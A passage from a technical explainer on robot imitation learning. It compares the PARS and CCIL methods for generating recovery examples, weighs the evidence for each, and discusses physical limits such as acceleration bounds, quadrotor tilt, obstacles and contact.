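Flow matching is related to diffusion, and ACT is an established transformer-based chunking method. PARS did at least as well as the original on 42 to 48 of the tasks, depending on the policy.

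These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the results for PARS use the best setting for each task. If the same 50 test runs per task were used both to choose the setting and to score it, picking the best of three equally good settings could raise the score by up to about six points through luck.

A separate measurement supports the explanation that PARS teaches recovery. Park and Lee took states in which the original policies had left the demonstrated path and measured how far the newly predicted joint positions were from the nearest demonstrated ones. With PARS, four of the six policies made predictions that ended closer to the demonstrations than they started. The other two, both diffusion policies, still moved away, but much less than without PARS.

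### Returns from a learned model

PARS suits machines that follow commands fairly accurately. For other machines, the engineer needs to know which action leads back to a demonstrated state, and *CCIL* (Ke et al., 2023) tries to learn this from the demonstrations. It fits a model of the dynamics to the recorded transitions, then searches for nearby states and actions that the model predicts will lead to a demonstrated state. It keeps only the examples whose estimated error is small enough and adds them to the data for ordinary behavior cloning.

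The method assumes that neither the machine's behavior nor the model's predictions change abruptly, so a model that is accurate at a recorded state is also fairly accurate near it.

With the correct model of x' = 1.1x + u, an action of −1.1 centimeters corrects a one-centimeter offset and reaches the demonstrated state x = 0 in one step. The generated example is therefore (1, −1.1), a larger correction than the −0.6 the expert would have chosen.

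However, a narrow recording may not contain enough information to learn the correct model. Fifty copies of a transition in which offset 0 and action 0 lead to offset 0 contain no information about how a nonzero offset would grow or what a nonzero action would do. The two systems in Simchowitz and colleagues' challenging pair also produce the same recordings near the origin, so fitting a model to those recordings can't determine which correction is right. Demonstrations from varied starting states help, but the model is still least reliable in directions the expert never visited.

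The evidence for CCIL from other groups is modest. In Mehta and colleagues' driving task, CCIL did worse than Stable-BC, and the two combined did about as well as Stable-BC alone. On the RLBench tasks, CCIL succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for plain cloning. Those tests used single-step policies, all of which did poorly on these tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how CCIL would perform with action chunks.

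An engineer who still has the optimizer's model could use it instead of the learned one, or could use known feedback gains to label the altered states.

### When an invented return is physically wrong

An arm in free space can usually follow any smooth return that respects its speed and acceleration limits. Park and Lee derive a demanding condition under which the unsupervised first half stays within these limits. If the alterations are at most 0.01 radians in each of eight readings, the time step is 0.05 seconds, and the predicted positions shift by no more than the reading did, the condition requires a spare acceleration of 45 radians per second squared, which is more than most arms can deliver. In the experiments, motions with PARS were mostly closer to the demonstrated speeds and accelerations than those with conventional noise, although the diffusion policies still exceeded the acceleration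 limit in a noticeable share of steps.

A quadrotor has less freedom because it can't move sideways without tilting, so a smooth line back to the path may be impossible to fly. Even if it could tilt instantly, a quadrotor with a tilt limit of 20 degrees could shift sideways by at most about 0.9 meters in one second, starting and finishing with no sideways speed. A training example that required a return from two meters away in that time would teach a maneuver the aircraft can't perform.

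Obstacles and contact can make the generated data wrong in different ways. A small change to the joint reading may place the arm inside a shelf, or the invented motion may pass through one. If the robot is holding a cup, moving its hand also moves the cup, but PARS changes only the reading of the hand, so the network trains on a situation that cannot occur. CCIL assumes continuity, which contact can break. A learned model may fail to predict a sudden loss of contact, and its error estimate may then be too low.

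Simulating the invented returns with the optimizer's model would expose many of these mistakes, including collisions and excessive thrust. It would not reveal that returning to the path is sometimes the wrong aim. If a gripper has closed next to a cup, the next step in the demonstration is to lift, so a robot that returns to the demonstrated path will lift an empty gripper. It needs to go back and grasp again, and neither PARS nor CCIL is designed to generate examples of this.
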